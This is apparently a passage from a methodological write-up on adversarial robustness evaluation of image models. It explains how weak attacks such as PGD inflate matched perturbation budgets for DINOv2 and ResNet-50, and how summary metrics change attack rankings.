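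An attack's ranking also depends on how researchers summarise its results. DeepFool and FAB cut the MNIST model's accuracy steeply at tiny ℓ2 budgets, but neither brought it below 1%. If the measure is the budget needed to reach 1% accuracy, both score infinity and rank below 135 other ℓ2 attacks, though they would be among the best if the target were 50%.

### What a weak attack does to a matched drop

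When ε is chosen to give every model the same drop in accuracy, it depends on how well the attack works as well as on how robust the model is. For DINOv2, interpolating between the published PGD results gives an ε of about 5.3/255 for 15% accuracy. But AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left no accuracy at 2/255, so the true ε must be below 2/255, and PGD overstates it by a factor of more than 2.6.

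PGD overstates the budget much less for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in that benchmark. It gives about 6.4/255 for 30% accuracy, while the stronger attacks give about 5.0/255, so it overstates the budget by a factor of about 1.3. Because PGD inflates DINOv2's budget more, matching with PGD would make that budget look much closer to the ResNet-50's than it is.

When all models are attacked with the same ε, a failed attack leaves a suspiciously high accuracy that a reader may question. When ε is instead chosen separately for each model so that all reach the same accuracy, a failed attack shows up only as a larger ε, which looks like robustness. Adding steps to the same attack may not expose the problem if its loss or gradients are at fault. A better test is to run a different strong attack on each model at its matched ε. If one model's accuracy then falls much further than another's,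 the original budgets were not matched.
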